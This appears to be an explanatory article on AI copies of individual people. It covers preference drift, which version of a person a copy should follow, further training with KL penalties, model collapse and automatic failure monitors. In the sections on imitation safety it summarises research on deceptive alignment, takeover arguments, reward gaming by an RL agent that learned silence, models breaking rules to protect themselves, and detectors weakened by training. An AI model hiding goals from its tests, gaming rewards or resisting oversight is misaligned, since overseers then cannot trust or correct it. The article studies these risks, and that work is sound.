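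Without this training, models playing a depressed patient tended to seem "cured" within a few turns. But Abdulhai and colleagues concede that their reward may also penalize justified changes. An analyst who revises a forecast after seeing new figures is still the same analyst, but a copy trained this way might refuse to revise it.

### Steady and wrong

A real person's state varies from day to day, so a faithful copy should vary too. In *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, Vaid and Whillans (2026) had language models rate the daily engagement, creativity and trust of 300 invented employees over six workdays. For known relationships, such as more conscientious people being more engaged, the models got the direction right 84.3% of the time on average. They mostly failed to reproduce how one person's ratings rise and fall together, and larger models weren't reliably better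 at this.

These experiments compared a copy with an assigned description, its own earlier behaviour or a standard assistant. None measured how closely a copy resembled a named individual over a long conversation. Even the targeted instructions in Leins and colleagues' experiment steered the student back to its behaviour in the first four turns, whether or not that behaviour had matched the description.

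Suppose an analyst rejects 30% of suppliers, but the copy rejects only 10% at handover because the analyst described their own habits too generously. If the copy still rejects 10% a year later, its measured drift is zero, but its rate is still 20 percentage points below the analyst's. If its rate drifts by d points, its distance from the analyst's rate can be anywhere between |20 − d| and 20 + d. A copy whose rate rises to 30% has drifted by 20 points and now matches the analyst's overall rate. A monitor that compares the copy's current behaviour with its behaviour at handover would flag the change, and a targeted instruction would push the rate back to 10%.

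## When the person changes and the copy does not

Suppose instead that the copy rejects 30% of suppliers at handover, as the analyst does, and never drifts. Six months later a supplier defrauds the company, and the analyst starts rejecting 50%. The copy's measured drift is still zero, but its rate is now 20 percentage points too low. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026), a China Daily report on AI models of former colleagues, quotes a product manager who calls such a model a static snapshot of someone who keeps learning.

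### How much people change in a few months

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants rated 52 everyday preferences, from spicy food to risk, on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, picked six preferences it might affect, and rated those six before and after.

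The main estimate uses 470 events that went ahead and had complete ratings. After 17.5% of them, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). These ratings moved by 3.64 points on average, more than half the length of the scale. The share depends heavily on the threshold, rising to 45.7% at two points and falling to 6.6% at four.

Some of this movement is probably noise. Li and colleagues report no comparison with planned events that fell through, so it's unclear how many of the changes the events caused. If each rating independently had a 13% chance of moving three points because of a passing mood or a careless click, about 17.5% of events would meet the criterion by chance. The sample is also narrow. About 87% of participants worked in data annotation or AI training, and all but one said they were between 18 and 39.

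To see what such a rate could mean for a copy, suppose a person has one such event a month and each has an independent 17.5% chance of changing their preferences this much. The chance of at least one such change within a year is

1 − 0.825¹² = 0.90.

Using the ends of the confidence interval gives 82% and 95%. This calculation is only an illustration, because nobody measured how often such events occur in ordinary life, and the changes may not be independent. If the same 17.5% of people changed at every event and the rest never did, the share who had changed after a year would still be 17.5%. Some changes also reverse, and a new taste in restaurants may not affect any decision the copy makes.

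People can also change without a notable event. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists cultural drift and generational change alongside abrupt shifts in circumstances.

Some evidence suggests that a fixed model's error grows as its data age. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. The researchers then trained a model on each person's answers from one session and tested it on later ones. For people whose answers and apparent reasoning were both unstable, the model's error rose with the number of questions since training, and the rise was clear for three of the four training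 sessions. The error rose less for everyone else.

### Whether a copy can work out what changed

ConformalDAgger, described earlier, uses the demonstrator's answers to detect changes in the demonstrator, so it can't detect them after handover, when the answers stop. A copy might still learn about events in the person's life, such as a promotion mentioned in an email, and infer what the person now wants.

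Li and colleagues tested language models on this kind of inference. They generated six months of conversations with an AI assistant for each of 360 invented users. One user likes Socratic discussion, then becomes a chief executive and prefers direct advice. The user mentions the new job but not the new preference. The model reads the history and picks the most suitable of five replies. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

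A model that spread its errors evenly over the four wrong replies would pick the outdated one in 25% of its errors. All 25 models in the main test picked it more often than that, in 29.2% of their errors on average. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of questions correctly. Scores were low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had got wrong without the history.

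The old preference influenced the models' answers less than these results suggest. The models answered 25.1% of questions correctly when the preference had changed and 27.9% when it hadn't, so most of their difficulty did not come from the change. The excess of outdated answers also came mainly from conversations written by OpenAI's o3, where the rate was 38.2%, compared with 25.7% and 24.6% for the other two models that wrote conversations.

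A smaller experiment better isolates the failure to update. On 200 questions, Li and colleagues gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only the relevant conversations. The models scored 27.0% and 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. People could usually infer the new preference without that sentence. Three annotators saw the old preference and the user's messages about the event, and a majority chose the intended new one in 87% of 60 cases, though they had the advantage of knowing which event to consider.

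Searching the history didn't solve the problem. A keyword search found the conversation about the event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. A message about a new job shares few words with a later question about how to give advice. One line from the analyst, such as "since the fraud, I want two references from every new supplier", could help the copy more than a search, but the analyst would have to remember to add it.

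Telling a twin the date and the news seems to do little to improve its accuracy, although the evidence is limited. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* used a survey that questioned the same Americans in 16 waves between April 2020 and January 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers varied whether the prompt gave the survey date and described the pandemic at that time. In the wave they studied most closely, this changed the accuracy of three of the four models by at most half a percentage point. Describing an invented pandemic instead made no more difference to those three. The researchers also gave one model the date and real background information for all 16 waves and found no consistent gain.

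The models usually recognised the date but made little use of it. However, each twin's prompt already contained the person's other answers from the same wave, so the date could add little. A test closer to handover would build the twin from the April answers and use it to predict the January answers.

### Which version of the person to copy

Even a copy that could follow every change would need to know which changes to follow. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. To describe such cases, they write θ for a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R_θ for how a person in that state scores an action. Three of the objectives they compare correspond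 to three possible targets for a copy:

- **The person at handover:** add up R_θ₀ over all decisions, where θ₀ is the state at the start.
- **The person now:** add up R_θₜ, using the state θₜ at the time of each decision.
- **The person on reflection:** add up R_θ*, where θ* is a state that somebody has singled out as authoritative.

These scores are for an assistant that serves a person, but the developer of a copy faces the same choice about whose decisions it should reproduce. If no single policy is best by the person's standards in every state they could reach, the developer can't settle that choice mathematically.

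The person at handover agreed to the copy and supplied the evidence for it. People also sometimes want an earlier decision to bind them, as Alice did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes *precedent autonomy* in medical ethics, in which a patient who can no longer decide is treated according to a decision they made in advance for that situation.

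A well-known test case is Margo, who has dementia and seems happy, but earlier refused life-prolonging treatment for this condition. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* recounts the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that her earlier refusal should prevail and that ignoring it would be the greater cruelty. Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, gives more weight to the interests Margo has now. Dworkin's argument depends on Margo having lost the capacity to decide, so it gives a copy no reason to overrule an analyst who has simply learned something since handover. Carroll and colleagues call the danger of holding to earlier preferences *lock-in*. For example, a therapy chatbot that serves a user's initial preferences may keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the user would otherwise have come to question.

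The copy should arguably act as the person would now, because they live with the consequences and its messages go out in their name. For an analyst on leave, the current self is the obvious target, since the analyst would correct the copy by that standard after coming back. But this target requires up-to-date information about the person, and it includes their bad moods.

The third target, the person on reflection, would leave out moods and slips but keep considered changes of mind, and these can be hard to tell apart. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired or may have worked out what mattered to them, and their choices alone don't show which. Nobody can score a copy directly against this target, because the records show what the analyst decided, not what they would have decided after more thought.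 The analyst could help before handover by writing down which kinds of change the copy should follow.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew proposes that people whose values may change treat themselves as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. A simple way to combine the selves is a weighted average. Suppose the analyst at handover scores a quick approval at 10 and a full check at 4, while the analyst now scores them at 3 and 8. If the earlier self has weight w, the quick approval gets 3 + 7w and the full check gets 8 − 4w, so the quick approval scores higher when w is above 5/11, or about 45%. To use this average, somebody has to choose w and decide that a point means the same to both selves.

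### Twins of people who have left or died

A game media company in Shandong, China, kept an AI avatar of a human-resources specialist who had resigned. According to The Jerusalem Post, the specialist had consented, and the avatar handles interview invitations, slides and spreadsheets, though a colleague called it "a bit clumsy".

For such tasks, it is reasonable for the copy to imitate the person as they were at handover. The specialist consented to a copy of the work done at the company, and the employer has no obvious claim to anything the specialist has learned since. *Arriving Now….. The Digital Twin* (2025) suggests that whatever people create at work belongs to the employer, and recommends using digital twins to keep the knowledge of people who leave. Hou quotes a law professor who distinguishes work data, which a company may own, from the broader abilities an employee has built up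 over years.

The avatar's new decisions are not the specialist's, regardless of who owns the records. If the company changes its hiring policy, an avatar that faithfully copies the specialist will still apply the old one. Colleagues can correct it, but each correction replaces some of what it learned from the specialist with the company's current practice. Its label should therefore give the handover date as well as the specialist's name.

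When a person has died, there is no current version of them to compare with the copy. Hou describes Colin, a student whose father died suddenly in 2021. Colin built a model of him from the messages and voice recordings he left. When Colin told the model about his university, it expressed pride in his doctorate. His father's records can't contain a reaction to that news, so the reply can only be a guess at what he would have said.

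Doctors and families face a similar task under the standard of *substituted judgment*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as reconstructing the decision a patient would have made if able. By analogy, a written instruction about selling the family home should count for more than a twin's inference from old messages. The twin's guess also becomes less definite with time, because Colin's father might have changed had he lived, and no record shows how. Colin says the model helped him and his mother grieve, but it could do that without accurately predicting what his father would think today.

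### When the person adapts to the copy

The copy can also cause the person to change. An analyst who reads the copy's decisions every week, for example, may pick up its habits. Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences someone if their state of mind develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. By this definition, a copy can influence its demonstrator without anyone intending it.

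Suppose the analyst who began rejecting 50% of suppliers after the fraud sees the copy rejecting only 30%, and gradually returns to 35%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 5 although the copy hasn't changed. The analyst may have learned something if the suppliers the copy approved proved sound, but if the analyst just got used to the copy's decisions, the closer agreement doesn't show that the copy is better. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that satisfying people's stated preferences doesn't show whether a system respected their choices or shaped what they want. Richard Skellett's remark that he hardly ever disagrees with his twin fits either explanation.

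Asking the person whether they approve doesn't fully settle the matter. Pettigrew discusses an objection that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raise to judging a nudge by whether people endorse it afterwards. If the nudge changed their values, they may endorse it only because of that change.

A copy trained only to imitate has no incentive to change anyone, but training it to win the person's approval can create one. In an example by Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. Over three steps, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises his ratings as he gives them will convert him.

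Using the initial preferences instead doesn't reliably prevent this. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there. Looking only one step ahead also fails in some cases, since clickbait gets a click immediately but loses the user's trust later.

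Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious allows a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every state of mind they could reach. In Bob's case, this permits only inaction. The objective resembles the method of Cohen and colleagues, whose copy acts alone only to the extent that its models of the demonstrator agree. Under a similar rule, an analyst's copy could keep scheduling meetings, where the analyst's wishes have not changed, and leave supplier decisions to a colleague.

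These examples are constructed, and Carroll and colleagues leave tests with real human data to future work, so the examples don't show how strongly people adapt to their own copies. An audit needs a record of how the analyst and the copy each made decisions at handover to tell which of them has changed.

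## Training the copy further without the person

After handover, a developer can keep training the copy without the person, by rewarding it for good results or by adding its own answers to its training data. Both methods weaken a common argument for imitation, that a good copy should be about as safe as the person it copies.

### The case that pure imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend this argument for the most extreme risk, human extinction. They argue that a very capable program trained only to imitate people would probably not cause it. No person has ever gained control over all of humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they had. A program that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person, but it is trained to be indistinguishable from one. They therefore expect a high standard of rigour from anyone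 who predicts that a program trained this way would be dangerous.

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments for that prediction. David Krueger (2019) suggested that "achieve this goal optimally" is often a simpler rule than "achieve it as a person would", so a program might learn the simpler one. Cohen and Hutter reply that the program has to fit all its data, and that even very thorough human work looks nothing like taking over the world to ensure a result. Gwern Branwen (2022) imagined a program that mistakes its recent output for the start of a story about an AI takeover and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that the program would then be imitating a human author, who can describe a takeover but doesn't know how to carry one out.

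Paul Christiano (2016) raised the possibility that a program weighing many explanations of its data might give substantial weight to one in which intelligent beings elsewhere are producing the data and will later insert harmful errors on purpose. He considers this possible but unlikely. Cohen and Hutter answer that a simpler explanation, in which the data come directly from the world those beings would be simulating, fits equally well.

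### Hidden goals inside the imitator

The other three arguments concern a part of the program that pursues a goal of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction requires deciding what to think about, and that a part of the program would do this with accuracy as its goal. Control over humanity would give that part more resources for making accurate predictions.

Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part needs a model of what its choices do. So far, its choices have only affected the calculation that leads to the next prediction, so a model limited to that calculation explains everything it has observed. A model in which its choices also affect the outside world needs an extra component that no observation supports. Because the part helps to predict people, it may contain a lot of information about the world, but it has no evidence that its choices can change anything there.

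Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a program able to simulate a person's planning must be able to plan, and that by planning it would discover the advantages of taking control. Cohen and Hutter object that human planning is fairly lazy, and that making a plan is different from carrying it out. To predict an analyst's next email, a copy might work out several ways to win a contract as an intermediate step, but it still sends the email it predicts the analyst would send.

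The most detailed argument, *deceptive alignment*, goes back to Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019). Suppose training produces a program with two parts. An imitator works out what the analyst would do, and a gatekeeper with its own goal decides whether to pass that answer on. During training the gatekeeper always passes the answer on, because training would otherwise alter it. After handover it acts on its own goal. Checking the program against the recordings can't distinguish it from an honest copy.

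Cohen and Hutter give two replies. First, to behave this way, the gatekeeper must believe that its world continues after the next training update and that the program's future actions will serve its goal. Imitation training favours neither belief, because neither improves the predictions. Second, the gatekeeper is useless during training, since a fixed "yes" would have the same effect. Training therefore tends to reuse the gatekeeper's weights for something that improves the predictions, and the gatekeeper can't prevent this because its only safe choice is to keep saying yes.

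They concede that this second reply is not decisive. It depends on the program's architecture and becomes more complicated if the imitator and the gatekeeper share weights. Cohen and Hutter report no experiments, so the whole exchange rests on plausibility arguments.

### Powers the person never had

Critics object that people have failed to take over the world because they couldn't, which shows little about what they would do if they could. Defenders answer that most people's desire for more wealth or power shrinks as they gain it, and that hardly anyone would want human extinction. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody has observed a person with the power to take over the world. Even if the guess is right, a person who wanted to rule could still become a tyrant without wanting extinction.

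The same gap appears on a smaller scale when a copy gets more authority than the person had. Suppose an analyst could approve purchases of up to €10,000, and the company raises the copy's limit to €10 million or runs a thousand instances of it at once. The analyst's records contain no decisions made under those conditions, so even a perfect fit to the records doesn't determine what the copy will do.

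The safety argument also covers only pure imitation, and imitation limits what a program can achieve. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it imitates. A person keeps learning on the job for years, while a copy with fixed weights learns only from what fits in its context. Developers therefore have good reasons to train the copy further, after which it is only partly an imitator. Cohen and Hutter explicitly exclude agents trained to be as competent as possible over long periods, which they consider a serious danger.

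### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, and training makes those that lead to high rewards more likely. An employer might reward an analyst's copy for fast replies and good client ratings. These rewards leave out much of what the analyst cares about, so the copy could score well by promising clients whatever they ask for.

A common safeguard is to penalise the copy for moving away from the policy it learned by imitation. Training then maximises

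expected reward − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is a frozen version of the imitation, called the *base policy*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence covers the whole run. It is the average, over runs of π, of the sum of ln(π(a | s)/π₀(a | s)) for all decisions.

For a single decision, the best policy multiplies each of the base policy's probabilities by e^(reward/λ) and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a copy refuses one request in ten, as its manager does. If granting a request earns a reward of 1, refusing earns 0 and λ is 0.5, the odds of granting rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The copy then refuses only 1.5% of requests, and the KL divergence for the decision is just 0.06.

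Some developers set a fixed KL budget instead. If the base policy follows a course of action with probability p, a policy that always follows it has a divergence of ln(1/p) *nats* (units based on the natural logarithm). A budget of 10 nats therefore allows the trained policy to always do something that the base policy does only once in 22,026 runs. A budget of 20 nats allows the same for something the base policy does once in 485 million runs.

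The base policy is only a model of the person, so the penalty can allow actions the person would never take. If the base policy were the person, those actions would have probability zero, and the penalty for taking them would be infinite. Suppose an analyst never sends confidential figures to a client, but the copy gives this a probability of 0.1%. The analyst's divergence from the copy is only 0.001 nats, so the copy looks like an excellent imitation. Yet further training could make the copy leak the figures every time, with a penalty of ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats.

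### Why a careful imitator rules out so little

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this weakness can persist however much data the imitator has. They analyse a *Bayesian imitator*, which averages the predictions of every computable model of the demonstrator, giving more weight to models that fit the records better and need shorter programs.

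For any model that fits the analyst's records, one can write a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, such as the first request from a client in Iceland, and then does whatever earns the most reward. Both models predict the records equally well, so the records are no evidence against the variant. The variant's only disadvantage is that its program is longer. If it is Δ bits longer, the variant's weight stays at least 2^(−Δ) times the original model's until the event occurs.

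The Bayesian imitator must therefore assign some probability to a sudden switch to pure reward-seeking, even if the analyst would never make one. Reinforcement learning can make this unlikely switch certain with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 0.69 × Δ nats. This divergence is the same however long the copy acts after the switch.

More recordings hardly help. They include some simple events that had never happened before, so the variant has to wait for a more complicated new event. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

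Switching could still add substantial divergence. If the variant needs 1,000 extra bits, for example, the switch adds 693 nats. Even a limit as low as 0.01 nats per token permits 1,000 nats over 100,000 tokens. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence over a run instead of the average per token.

Changing the measure of distance doesn't solve the problem. Limiting the *total variation distance* restricts how much the probability of any outcome can change, but Cohen and colleagues prove that only reward-maximising actions then become more likely, even if the base policy copies the person perfectly.

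### The teacher that learned to say nothing

No computer can run the ideal Bayesian imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. Mixtral served as the base policy and also wrote a student's lines in a conversation, while the agent in training wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, a separate program rated how positive it sounded from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

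With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so many fit into one conversation and their rewards add up. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. It used most of its budget in the first few exchanges, after which silence was the likely continuation under the base model. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same less consistently.

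Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. If they are right, the 10-nat agent diverged from real teachers by more than the 10 nats it was allowed to diverge from the base model. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time. The effect didn't weaken in longer conversations, and at 20 nats the teacher was silent for a larger share of its turns in them.

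The experiment shows that a model trained to predict human text can let an agent adopt a simple, inhuman pattern while using little of its budget. By analogy, an analyst's copy rewarded for speed might settle on approving every request. The experiment is small, with three training runs for each budget after Cohen and colleagues discarded one poorly trained agent. It also doesn't show that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple, since silence would have been simple under any reward.

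### A stricter base policy

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base policy with the cautious copy they tested on the travel agency. This copy gives each action the lowest probability that any top model gives it. As long as the true model of the person is among the top models, this probability is never higher than the person's own. A policy therefore diverges from the cautious copy at least as much as it diverges from the person, so limiting its divergence from the copy also limits its divergence from the person.

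In the earlier example of the manager, the two top models assigned probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 to granting a request. A policy that always grants requests has a divergence of ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, from the cautious copy. If the first model is the true one, the policy's divergence from the manager is 0.11 nats. The rule is too strict in this case, which is safer than being too lenient.

An agent held to this base policy, like the cautious copy itself, must sometimes ask the person or do nothing. After handover it cannot ask, so in those cases it must do nothing. The base policy is also impractical to compute for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible.

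In a LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one commenter argued that rewards can be a good guide where past behaviour isn't. Curing malaria would be worth rewarding even if it took steps that no person would have thought of. This objection is fair for an agent meant to outperform people, but the developer of a copy of an individual wants to prevent steps that the person would never take.

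### Learning from the copy's own output

A copy's behavior can also drift from the person's even without reward training. After a year, an analyst's sent-mail folder may contain more messages from the copy than from the analyst. If the developer retrains the copy on that folder, the copy learns partly from its own messages.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that models decline when each generation learns from the output of the one before, which they call *model collapse*. Rare cases disappear early, and later generations produce data that looks little like the original. The decline comes from the limited size of each sample, models that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training.

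Sampling alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose an analyst refers 1% of messages to the legal department, and each new copy learns only from 100 decisions by the previous one. The chance that the first 100 decisions contain no referral is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and a copy that has seen no referrals never makes one. If this continues indefinitely, there is a 99% chance that the copies end up referring nothing and a 1% chance that they end up referring everything. With 10,000 decisions per generation, referrals would last much longer. But if each copy always takes its most probable action, referrals could vanish in the first generation, however large the sample.

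Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on output from earlier generations of the model. They measured *perplexity*, which is roughly how many equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. Perplexity was 34 after training on the Wikipedia text and rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations were trained without it. When a random 10% of the original text was included in every round, performance declined only slightly. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that the first model would never have produced.

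### Keeping the person's records

In practice, a developer has little reason to delete the analyst's original messages. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two approaches, replacing the old data in every generation and adding the new output to it. Small language models trained on simple children's stories became steadily worse at predicting the original stories when the data was replaced, but stayed equally good or improved slightly when it accumulated.

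They also proved a result for linear regression, where each model fits a line to noisy data. If E is the first model's error, the nth model's error is n × E when new data replace old. When data accumulate, it is

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds 1.645 × E. The nth batch makes up only 1/n of the training data, so its random noise adds only 1/n² to the squared error.

This calculation assumes that each model's errors are random, but a copy may instead err consistently in one direction. Suppose the analyst refers 10% of messages to the legal department, and each copy refers messages at 80% of the rate in its training data. The table compares the tenth copy under both kinds of error. The last row extends the calculation to training sets in which the same human records always make up half the data.

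| Training data for each new copy | Random errors: squared error relative to the first copy | Consistent bias: share of messages referred |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous copy's output | 10 | 1.1% |
| Human records plus all copies' output | 1.55 | 5.4% |
| Half human records, half the previous copy's output | 1.33 | 6.7% |

If the bias is consistent, accumulating data slows the loss but doesn't stop it, because the human records become a shrinking share of the total. Keeping that share fixed stops the loss, though at a rate below the analyst's. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw a slow loss of this kind in a model that generates faces. Even with accumulated data, the model kept getting worse and stopped producing details such as glasses, though it preserved major features.

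### What later work adds

Researchers still disagree about how serious collapse is, partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 earlier publications, from a small rise in average error to the disappearance of rare data. They argue that the most catastrophic predictions depend on developers discarding all earlier data, but they take the loss of rare cases seriously. That loss may matter most for a copy of an individual, since a person's unusual habits distinguish them from any competent colleague.

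A bounded error can also be larger than necessary. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data ends up worse than one trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is consistent with Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because a model's error can stay the same across generations without falling as data are added.

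The type of synthetic data matters too. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents on tasks such as programming and web browsing. Collapse began when synthetic data outnumbered real data by about 1.4 to 1 for the agents' own runs, 3.4 to 1 for tasks and 9.4 to 1 for environments. They think the limit depends on how closely each type of data is tied to an external truth. They measured success at tasks, so the limits could differ for agreement with a particular person.

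Outside checks can make synthetic data safer. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) has a model generate new questions but takes the answers from a strong, verified source. It also trains each new version from the same starting model, so changes to the weights don't accumulate. A developer could easily retrain an analyst's copy this way, but verified answers would be harder to get. A program can test whether code runs, but after handover nobody can verify how the analyst would have answered a question or whether they would have sent an email.

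### Repeated changes and a fixed test

In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal propose the *Alignment Drift Hypothesis*. It holds that a system which starts out aligned with its developers' intentions will generally become misaligned after enough small changes, even if the developers keep using fixed, unreliable tests to select for alignment. Faults accumulate because the developers correct only those that the tests detect.

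The hypothesis rests on a counting argument with three assumptions: there are many more ways to be secretly misaligned than to be aligned, training can turn an aligned agent into a secretly misaligned one without reducing its performance, and long training tends to end up wherever there are more possibilities. Clymer and colleagues know of no tests of these assumptions.

One simulation gave each of 10,000 agents its own probability of becoming misaligned and replaced those whose misalignment was detectable. The share of aligned agents fell only logarithmically with the number of steps, because selection removed many of the agents that drifted quickly. Misalignment built up much faster when few of the initial agents were slow to drift. In another toy model, training could also alter the detector, which gradually came to overestimate how aligned the system was. Alignment fell to zero unless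 weakening the detector carried a penalty.

Clymer and colleagues' small experiment with real models was inconclusive. They fine-tuned two models on ordinary instructions and then tested whether the models would break the law to protect themselves. Llama 3 70B hardly changed, while GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so. The researchers expect the hypothesis to be either wrong or harmless in practice.

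The hypothesis is more plausible if "aligned" means agreeing with a particular analyst. A secretly misaligned system has to hide its goals from tests designed to find them, but a copy that has lost some of the analyst's habits can do good work and make different choices without hiding anything. Suppose a fixed test covers 30% of the analyst's habits, and each update changes 1% of the habits still intact, at random. If the developer repairs everything the test detects, the copy still scores 100% after 50 updates, but only 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, of the untested habits are intact, which makes 72% of all habits. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real copy.

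### When the provider replaces the model

A twin built from a prompt and a person's records runs on a language model that usually belongs to another company. If the provider replaces that model, the twin's policy can change suddenly, even though its owner hasn't retrained it or edited its files. If the twin calls the model by a general name that the provider can point to a newer version, the owner may not notice the replacement.

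None of the digital twin studies described earlier measured the effect of replacing one model with another, but differences between models suggest that a replacement could matter. After the same work session, some of Ding and colleagues' models drifted far more than others. Even if the old and new models had similar accuracy scores, their decisions could differ a lot, because they may disagree with the analyst in different cases.

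A developer can avoid unannounced changes by running an open-weight model on the company's own computers. Specifying an exact version of a commercial model also works, but only until the provider withdraws it.

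## Warning signals that need no human judgement

After handover, nobody compares the copy's choices with the analyst's, but software can still record the copy's inputs and outputs. If the company runs the model itself, software can also record the model's internal activity. An automatic monitor turns these records into a score and raises an alarm when the score is unusually high. Researchers have tested such monitors extensively on robots that learned by imitation.

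### Setting the threshold

In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), software computes a score from the last few observations and actions, and the developer sets the alarm threshold from successful runs. With 99 successful runs, for example, the developer records the highest score in each run and sets the threshold at the 95th smallest of those 99 scores. By conformal prediction, a new successful run from the same source then has a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm. Successful runs don't provide a similar limit on the chance of missing a failure.

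Somebody also has to decide which runs were successful. Anyone can see whether a robot has closed the box. For an analyst's copy, a day is successful if the copy agreed with the analyst, so the analyst has to check some complete days before handover. If the developer uses unchecked days instead, any mistake the copy makes every day counts as normal.

### Unfamiliar inputs and disagreeing copies

*Random network distillation* measures novelty with two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change. The developer trains the second to reproduce the first one's output on inputs from successful runs. The two outputs nearly match on familiar inputs and differ more on unfamiliar ones, so the gap between them serves as a novelty score. For an agent trained to imitate an analyst, a high score might reveal the first request under a new regulation.

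Disagreement within an ensemble of networks can also trigger an alarm. Menda and colleagues used the spread of ten networks' outputs as a proxy for danger, because a competent demonstrator avoids dangerous situations and so leaves few recordings of them. This reasoning applies better to driving near a wall than to office work, where an unfamiliar request may be harmless.

Unfamiliar inputs are weak evidence that a robot is failing. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), Agia, Sinha and colleagues tested three detectors that compare camera images with those from successful runs. When the researchers changed the size of a box that simulated robots had to close, all three detectors flagged every run, whether it failed or succeeded.

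Agreement among copies is weak evidence that they are right, because the spread of their estimates reflects only their random errors, not the error they share. Suppose ten copies estimate a client's budget, and each estimate has a shared error of 3 and an independent random error with variance 4. The expected squared error is 9 + 4 = 13 for one copy and 9 + 0.4 = 9.4 for the average of all ten.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a robot policy that had learned a single wording for each task. The policy succeeded in 85.6% of trials with that wording and 47.6% with a paraphrase. Sampling four actions for the paraphrase and choosing the one closest to the others raised success only to 58.0%.

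### Plans that contradict each other

Robot policies that act in chunks often plan further ahead than they act, so successive plans overlap. Agia and colleagues' monitor, Sentinel, samples a set of plans each time and measures how much it differs from the previous set over the period they share. It compares sets because two single plans can differ for good reason, such as when there are two safe ways around an obstacle. Sentinel adds up these differences during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of totals from successful runs.

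This check can detect when a robot keeps switching between going left and right. In the box-closing task, where most failures were erratic, it detected 99% of failures and flagged 6% of successful runs. But in simulated tests where the robot mostly failed by steadily doing the wrong thing, it detected only 44% of failures.

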